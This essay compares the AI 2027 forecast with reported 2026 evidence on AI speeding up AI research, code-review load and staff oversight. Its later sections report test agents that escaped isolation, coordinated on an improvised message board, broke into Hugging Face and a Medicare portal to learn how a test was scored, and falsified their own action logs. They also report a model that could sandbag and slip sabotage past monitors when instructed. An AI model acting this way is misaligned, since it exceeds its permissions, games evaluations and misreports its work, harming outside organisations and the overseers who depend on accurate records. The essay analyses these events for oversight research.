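In AI 2027, OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, about 2 by the end of the year and 3 in January 2027. Real companies rarely report such a direct measure. They mostly publish how much work they give to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, and how often the agents succeed. A company can also track how fast its models' test scores rise. This is the closest measure to the multiplier, although more computing power also raises scores.

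### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research staff was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and a member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked, up from less than one before June.

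The ratio counts hours, so an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much as one that spends a day making a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In AI 2027, by comparison, Agent-3 gives OpenBrain about 900 times as much coding labour as its own researchers could supply.

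OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI still announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

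In November the company reported how often agents finish a task on their own. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated success on two-to-four-hour tasks rises from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The average hides large differences between kinds of work. The Russian technology site iXBT lists some of them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

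| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned what agents are good at and delegate more of that work.

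By October the median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that agents make each person at least

$$\frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.7$$

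times as productive. The effect on research would be smaller, since experiments still have to wait for chips. The staff would also part with a smaller share of their chips than of their colleagues, which fits the scenario's assumption that chips are the scarcer resource.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's figures are more dramatic, though most are harder to interpret. Its AI model, Claude, writes about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human review of that code has become the constraint, an example of Amdahl's law.

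Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Somebody who believed this should be willing to give up more than 90% of their team to keep the agents, but the median answer at OpenAI was 40%. The two companies' staff and tools differ, but the form of the question probably explains part of the gap, because people have to think harder when asked what they would give up.

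METR calls the Slack answers very weak evidence. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, it had already criticised an earlier survey, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. Those tools were much weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff now use, so the trial is a better reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps than to conclude that agents don't help.

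Anthropic's formal threshold for AI speeding up its research is met when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI, according to its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, raised the estimate to 1.7 times.

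### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The report concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR allows a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for the true speed-up. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The training runs for three of these finished between July and October, so a few recent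 points strongly influence the estimate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

These estimates make it possible to work out a rough multiplier. Suppose progress is *g* times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase. Using the earlier assumption that algorithms account for half of normal progress, the multiplier is

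$$m = 2\left[1 + 0.8(g-1)\right] - 1 = 1 + 1.6(g-1)$$

| METR's estimate of the pace | Implied multiplier | When OpenBrain has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end) | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models included) | 1.6 | During 2026 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 2.4 | Around the start of 2027 |
| 3 (high end) | 4.2 | March 2027 or soon after |

Lorica (2026) gives the 1.4 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests. The possible lead in months also varies widely, but METR's central estimate puts Anthropic two or three months ahead of OpenBrain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI 2027 team, estimate a larger lead in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the scenario.

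The table's multipliers could be too low or too high. The multiplier compares a company with humans working alone, but AI was already helping a little during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, which would make the multipliers too low. On the other hand, METR says that growth in those years may have been unusually slow, and that its index might exaggerate real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check.

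Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defends the removal by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. METR takes no payment for its work but depends on companies for access, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether it can act as a check on them.

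Other companies don't show such a clear change. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that part of Anthropic's acceleration may be the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

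### How long a task agents can finish

Naam's main argument is that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can complete by more than 100 times. The scenario relies on METR's time horizons, which come from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is much messier. From data published by OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools.

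OpenAI's success rates can also show how much depends on the choice of 80%. METR usually describes the relationship between a task's length *t* and an AI's chance of success *p* with a curve of the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

Two success rates are enough to fix *a* and *b*. Placing OpenAI's two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

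| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task with 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length of task with 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% row extends the curve well beyond the data, so it is only a rough guide, but it may explain why Naam sees little progress where others see a lot. The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Agents now finish many more long tasks, but they still fail at too many short ones for researchers to stop checking their work.

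Even at a 50% success rate, AI's time horizon is much shorter on real work than on tests. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, about seven times OpenAI's figure of 2.2 hours. The AI safety group Redwood Research estimates a smaller gap. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, it estimates a two- or threefold gap between METR's tests and randomly selected tasks at AI companies, and doesn't think the gap is growing quickly. It also finds that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tests.

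An AI could be far ahead of the scenario on one kind of work and far behind on another. Naam is right that the length of the tasks an AI can complete in tests is a poor guide to what it can do unattended at a company. But the 100-fold gap is less damaging to the scenario than it sounds, because its forecast allowed for real tasks being harder than METR's. The slow improvement in reliability on short tasks matters more, since OpenBrain's staff can stop writing code only if Agent-3 almost never needs their help.

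### Who has the ideas

In the scenario, researchers keep their role a few months longer than engineers because of their research taste. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The company's researchers say that most of the important ideas come from people too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that they credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which the company launched in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from existing text, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key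 insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. The staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

Some researchers complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that the researchers had to review closely before using it in larger runs. They may overrate their own contribution, since few people like to credit software with a good idea. But OpenAI's September usage data are consistent with their complaint. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that its coding agents produced, while technical help and monitoring grew a lot.

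### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A company can double its research speed without starting the feedback loop that leaves OpenBrain's researchers behind, if further improvements become hard enough to find. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a formal model of whether AI's help with AI research could sustain an acceleration by itself.

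The available data can't yet test this. One of the calculations by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. AI's contribution, the part above 1, would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, so it doubled about every

$$\frac{6}{\log_2(0.7/0.2)} \approx 3.3 \text{ months}$$

That is very fast, but two points give only one doubling time, and it takes at least two to tell whether the doublings are getting shorter or longer. Companies also keep adding chips and staff, so it is hard to know how much of the acceleration would continue if they stopped.

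METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and wasn't confident. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Just before METR's report, the company had said it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

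### How the authors grade themselves

The AI 2027 team first checked the scenario against reality in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario's forecast was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's time horizons grew at 66% of the pace in the scenario's published graph. That graph contained an error, so the team also compared the growth with what its model should have shown, and found it was slightly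 faster, at 104% of the corrected pace.

The team averaged the results by category because nearly half of the predictions are about computing power. Giving every prediction equal weight would raise the grade to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The speed-up from AI, the measure that matters most for OpenBrain's employees, was well behind the scenario. At the end of 2025, the team thought AI was helping real companies about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start of the scenario. One of the authors explained on Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflects a lower estimate of the starting speed-up, rather than slow improvement afterwards. By then, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

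The team's dates have moved in both directions. When they began writing, Kokotajlo's median roughly matched the scenario's timeline, as Lifland told AXRP. It became later during 2025, then earlier in 2026:

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: medians from 2028 to 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding: Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
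| April 2026 | Full automation of coding: Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably in 2027 |

The April change came mainly from coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to about four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one.

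In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added another method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation. They estimate how much AI speeds up coding, work out how long the gain takes to double, and project it to the level that full automation would require. This avoids the problem with time horizons but depends on estimates of how much AI helps people, which are also unreliable.

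METR's report caused the largest change. Even the most aggressive version of the team's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The team then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, which it now defines as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AIs than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending recent progress in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's published graph of the share of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When the team keeps only the simulations in its main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median is February 2027, though adding the May estimate makes it later.

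The update unanimously forecasts that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The scenario puts it in August 2027, so the team is again close to its original date after a year of forecasting later ones. The different methods support each other less than they seem to, because several depend on the same METR estimate. The others rely largely on Anthropic's own graph or on employees' impressions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

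### The month that real laboratories most resemble

Real laboratories at the end of 2026 look most like OpenBrain in the second half of that year, when it is using Agent-1. Agent-1 solves well-specified problems quickly but struggles with long tasks, much like real agents that monitor a training run well but usually fail to launch one alone. Anthropic's pace may already match OpenBrain's in January 2027, when Agent-2 arrives. But Agent-2 is almost as good as top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, and nothing in OpenAI's figures suggests its agents are close to this.

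Anthropic and OpenAI are further from what the scenario describes for the spring and summer of 2027. In the scenario, Agent-3 takes over coding in March. In reality, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still have to review it, and OpenAI's agents succeed at only a quarter of the tasks that involve writing code to run its models. By June of the scenario, most of OpenBrain's researchers have nothing useful to add, whereas OpenAI's researchers still supply nearly all the central ideas.

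Real companies also differ from OpenBrain in their lead over rivals, which the multiplier doesn't measure. In early 2026 the AI 2027 team estimated that the leading American company was zero to two months ahead of its closest rival, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. Real companies are more like OpenBrain in their secrecy. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, and by November 2026 Anthropic was using models that were better than any it had released.

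Research taste is the hardest part to estimate. In the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This is better than Agent-2, which is at the 25th percentile in January 2027, and it doesn't fit what OpenAI's staff say about their agents. Anthropic's unreleased models may have much better taste than OpenAI's, or METR's estimate may be too high. Large amounts of coding and monitoring may also be able to speed up research this much without good taste. In that case the current pace is little help in predicting when AIs will be able to choose the experiments, and the researchers could keep that job longer than the new forecasts suggest. One of the OpenAI researchers who think people still have better ideas has no confidence that this will last.

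## Whether real staff keep track, and what they do when warned

OpenAI's researchers still come up with most of the important ideas, but they don't always know what their agents are doing. In July 2026, about 700 of those agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI found out only a week after the break-in ended. Events like this are relevant to the scenario's other two claims about OpenBrain's staff, that they lose track of the AIs' work and that they keep relying on the AIs after a warning.

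### Code review when output doubles

The best measurements come from a mid-sized software company, not an AI laboratory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of code changes per engineer using AI. The company reached it ten months later, in April 2026, when each developer was producing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of all changes as written by AI.

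Software companies keep track of their code largely through code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. This catches mistakes and lets people learn what the rest of the team is doing. At this company the number of changes rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and an AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People also commented on only 21% of changes, down from about 39%.

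These percentages make it look as if people reviewed less, but they reviewed more. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 at the end, which works out roughly as follows:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

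The staff commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes nobody looked at grew ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and handled the extra load by approving twice as many as before without comment. People can therefore lose track even if they work as hard as they did before.

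The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. It also misses faults that nobody noticed. Managers who see such a record have little reason to ask for more human review, much as OpenBrain's staff relax about Agent-3 after a summer of good short-term advice.

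The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so other software companies may have changed less. AI developers may have changed more, but the evidence about them is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the typical gap between these and the AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently. The clearest drop is among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". Colleagues reviewed less than 30% of their changes, down from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. Even that earlier rate was lower than other people's. Public code may also be a poor guide to how a laboratory handles the code behind its best models.

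Using AI to check AI doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They say AI review helps with quality and speed, but those who used it had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. One company, StrongDM, has given up on human review and tells its agents that people must not review the code.

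This is much milder than OpenBrain's position in June 2027, when the staff might be able to check less than 1% of the AIs' work. But output per person only had to double for a third of the changes to go through without anyone checking them.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenBrain's staff lose their best record of what the AIs are thinking when the company adopts neuralese. Real models still write out their reasoning, but in September 2026 that record became less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's "monitorability" has decreased compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning, usually another AI, can tell what the model is up to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording, "a substantial decrease", from the document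 published with the model.

Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when instructed, so they aren't evidence that it hides things on its own initiative. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text.

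OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is harder to interpret if monitoring has become less effective, because the number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves, *r*, and on the share of cases that the monitors catch, *d*:

$$\frac{r_{\text{Astra}}}{r_{\text{Sol}}} \approx \frac{0.5}{d_{\text{Astra}}/d_{\text{Sol}}}$$

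If the monitors catch 80% as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra misbehaves about 63% as often as Sol. If they catch only half as large a share, the two misbehave equally often. When a model's reasoning becomes less candid, a monitor that can also see its actions probably loses less than half its catch rate, so Astra probably does misbehave less than Sol, though perhaps by less than the difference in flags. OpenBrain's staff likewise can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. OpenAI is better placed because it can still ask a model to hide something and measure how often the model succeeds.

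The design of Astra worries some safety researchers more than these results do. Fortune (2026) reported that it is a looped Transformer, a network that runs its calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation between one piece of text and the next. The experts Fortune interviewed were less concerned that this made Astra itself harder to follow than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. Kokotajlo made this point to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

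Astra still writes out its reasoning, so it hasn't adopted neuralese. But it is a step in that direction, and it came seven months before the date AI 2027 guessed for the change.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. Most joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

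OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident on the same day in August. It includes a fairly detailed account of what people at the company noticed and when:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders trace the activity to the security test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
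| July 5–6 | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service; they take it offline and fix several weaknesses |
| July 7 | The security tests resume |
| July 11–13 | *The agents break into Hugging Face* |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, which has just disclosed a break-in, whether any of OpenAI's data is affected |
| July 19 | A new alert draws attention to the agents, but nobody connects them with Hugging Face |
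| July 20 | OpenAI learns that its own agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI made the connection by accident. It had found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so while dealing with its own break-in. The programmer Simon Willison calls this his favourite detail of the affair (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

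OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before July 11, and the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But its failure differed from the one in AI 2027, where OpenBrain's Oversight Committee reads the memo, understands the worry and decides to carry on. At OpenAI, the people who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that it existed or why it mattered. The company never weighed the danger against the benefit of continuing, because nobody in a position to do so had connected the warning signs.

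The staff lost track even though the agents reasoned in English rather than neuralese. Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning afterwards, and in it the agents discussed cheating quite openly and recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and outside their task. This evidence was there all along, but nobody acted on it in those weeks. According to OpenAI, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. It had switched some safeguards off for the test to measure the models' full abilities.

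OpenAI's loss of control is easier to repair than OpenBrain's because OpenAI can monitor the reasoning of all its agents, as it says it did for Astra. The incident also makes the scenario's claim about losing track more believable, since a well-staffed company lost control of about 1,200 agents for several days even though their thoughts were readable.

### Two months to notice the Medicare portal

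OpenAI took much longer to discover another incident. On June 18 one of its agents got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing because of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event, by emailing a general inbox. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, but accepted that it should have shared what it knew sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Australians hadn't noticed anything either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that their investigation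 would also examine why. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The delay between event and discovery matters more the faster the research goes. Multiplying the two real delays by OpenBrain's progress multipliers gives an idea of how much could happen at that company before anyone knew something was wrong:

| | From event to discovery | Progress at OpenBrain's pace in June 2027 | Progress at its pace in September 2027 |
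|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 3 months | 15 months |
| Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | 18 months | Nearly 8 years |

OpenBrain has AI monitors that read every line of code, so it might notice a crude break-in much sooner than OpenAI did. But Agent-4 is much better at avoiding detection than these agents, which left their messages where investigators could find them.

### Investigators who had to defer

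The clearest real case of people deferring to AI because they lacked time is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyze it, using about $400,000 worth of computing. This produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which they couldn't check properly either.

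They write that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

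The records weren't wholly reliable to begin with, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified small parts of the log of their own actions. When the agents gave a reason for wanting to do this, it was always to fool the program that scored the test, not people, but the false entries also mislead anyone trying to find out what happened.

OpenBrain's staff are in a similar position when Agent-3 monitors Agent-4, but they also defer because the AIs have better judgment than they do. The investigators relied on AI because it was fast, even though they believed that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written a more useful account. Staff may therefore start to defer well before AI surpasses them.

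### Pauses, and a pledge that Anthropic dropped

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quickly. It stopped the security test on July 20, reported that it had shut down the main model and related models by July 23, and ended all training and use of the main model on July 25. It had overlooked one version, which it found and shut down on July 29.

OpenAI did better than OpenBrain's committee does in the race ending, but it had much less to lose. Only a few of its staff used the model, purely for research, and the company never intended to release it, whereas OpenBrain can hardly run without Agent-4.

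The companies gave up more in their later decisions. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training of models meant for release, and in September it paused more work after further incidents. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of the results of internal safety tests. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations in August.

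These pauses are evidence against the portrayal. If the leading company was at most two months ahead, as the AI 2027 team estimated, a two-week pause could use up a quarter of its lead or more. OpenBrain has about the same lead over DeepCent, and in the race ending its leaders think stopping is too risky. It probably helped that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back work at around the same time, so each lost less ground to the other. OpenBrain can't count on DeepCent to do the same.

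But the pauses were short. Within weeks, OpenAI resumed the training it had paused in August, and by November it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving GPT-6.1 seems to have delayed its releases by about a month. A proper fix takes OpenBrain longer in the slowdown ending, but a month may have been enough for OpenAI, whose problem was partly unsecured access and missing monitoring. Its plan after the break-in also included changes to how it trains models and tests their alignment. Outsiders can't tell whether these changed what the models try to do or only made the bad behaviour rarer in tests, and OpenBrain's quick fixes leave the same uncertainty.

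In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had thus adopted in advance OpenBrain's reasoning about DeepCent, though FutureSearch had thought it the company most likely to slow down. Anthropic still halted work six months later, but only for some weeks and only for particular kinds of work, whereas the old pledge covered development itself.

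### The employees' letter and the dismissals

Real employees have been much more willing to speak up about safety than OpenBrain's, who protest only to keep their CEO. In July, after the break-in, more than 1,100 people working at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning about where the technology was heading. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the Hugging Face incident contributed to his decision, and his resignation drew lawmakers' attention.

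Three former OpenAI researchers complain of treatment that resembles OpenBrain's removal of possible whistleblowers. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter adopted.

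Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. Korbak says it gave him this reason only verbally and without details. In Wang's case the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says she needed the access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes her conclusion that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next".

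*Sacked OpenAI Insiders Say the Company Is Firing Anyone Who Warns* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the three deny leaking information about Astra's design. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's latest models used "opaque recurrence", which makes their reasoning hard to monitor. That report is the nearest real equivalent to the leak of OpenBrain's memo, although it revealed a design choice rather than evidence of a model misbehaving.

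OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader also strongly agreed with the recommendations in the open letter from the three, which were to keep working with outside evaluators, keep models' reasoning monitorable and let staff talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere.

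The public record doesn't show who is right about the motive. The effect on the remaining staff depends more on what they believe than on the actual motive, and the three say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. The three have an interest in saying so, but fear would be an unsurprising reaction to seeing the investigators' technical contact lose his job.

Their treatment still differs from what happens at OpenBrain, where the sidelined employees disappear from the story. These three made their case publicly within days and got a public answer. Outsiders also kept some access to the companies. Altman had promised in September to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and Anthropic let METR examine its research that autumn, though Anthropic then removed much of the evidence from the published report.

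### Plain warnings and ambiguous ones

A break-in at another company is about as clear as a warning can be. Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and no one could argue afterwards that it might have been a false alarm. Leaders who stop after a break-in might well carry on after signs as ambiguous as those OpenBrain's committee has.

The agents were also far weaker than Agent-4. Hundreds of them cooperated, but it was to cheat on a test, and they discussed it in reasoning that the company kept. Agent-4 is trying to design its own successor and is in charge of the systems that would expose it. Staff who needed nine days to trace the July 2026 agents would probably do worse against Agent-4.

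Most of what is known about these events also comes from the companies. Wijk and colleagues were independent, but OpenAI chose the dates they looked at and could remove confidential information, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The account of what the staff noticed in May and June therefore depends on OpenAI's word. Companies may have had other incidents that they haven't disclosed or haven't found, in which case they keep track less well than it appears. They may also be more cautious than they look, if they have quietly stopped risky projects.

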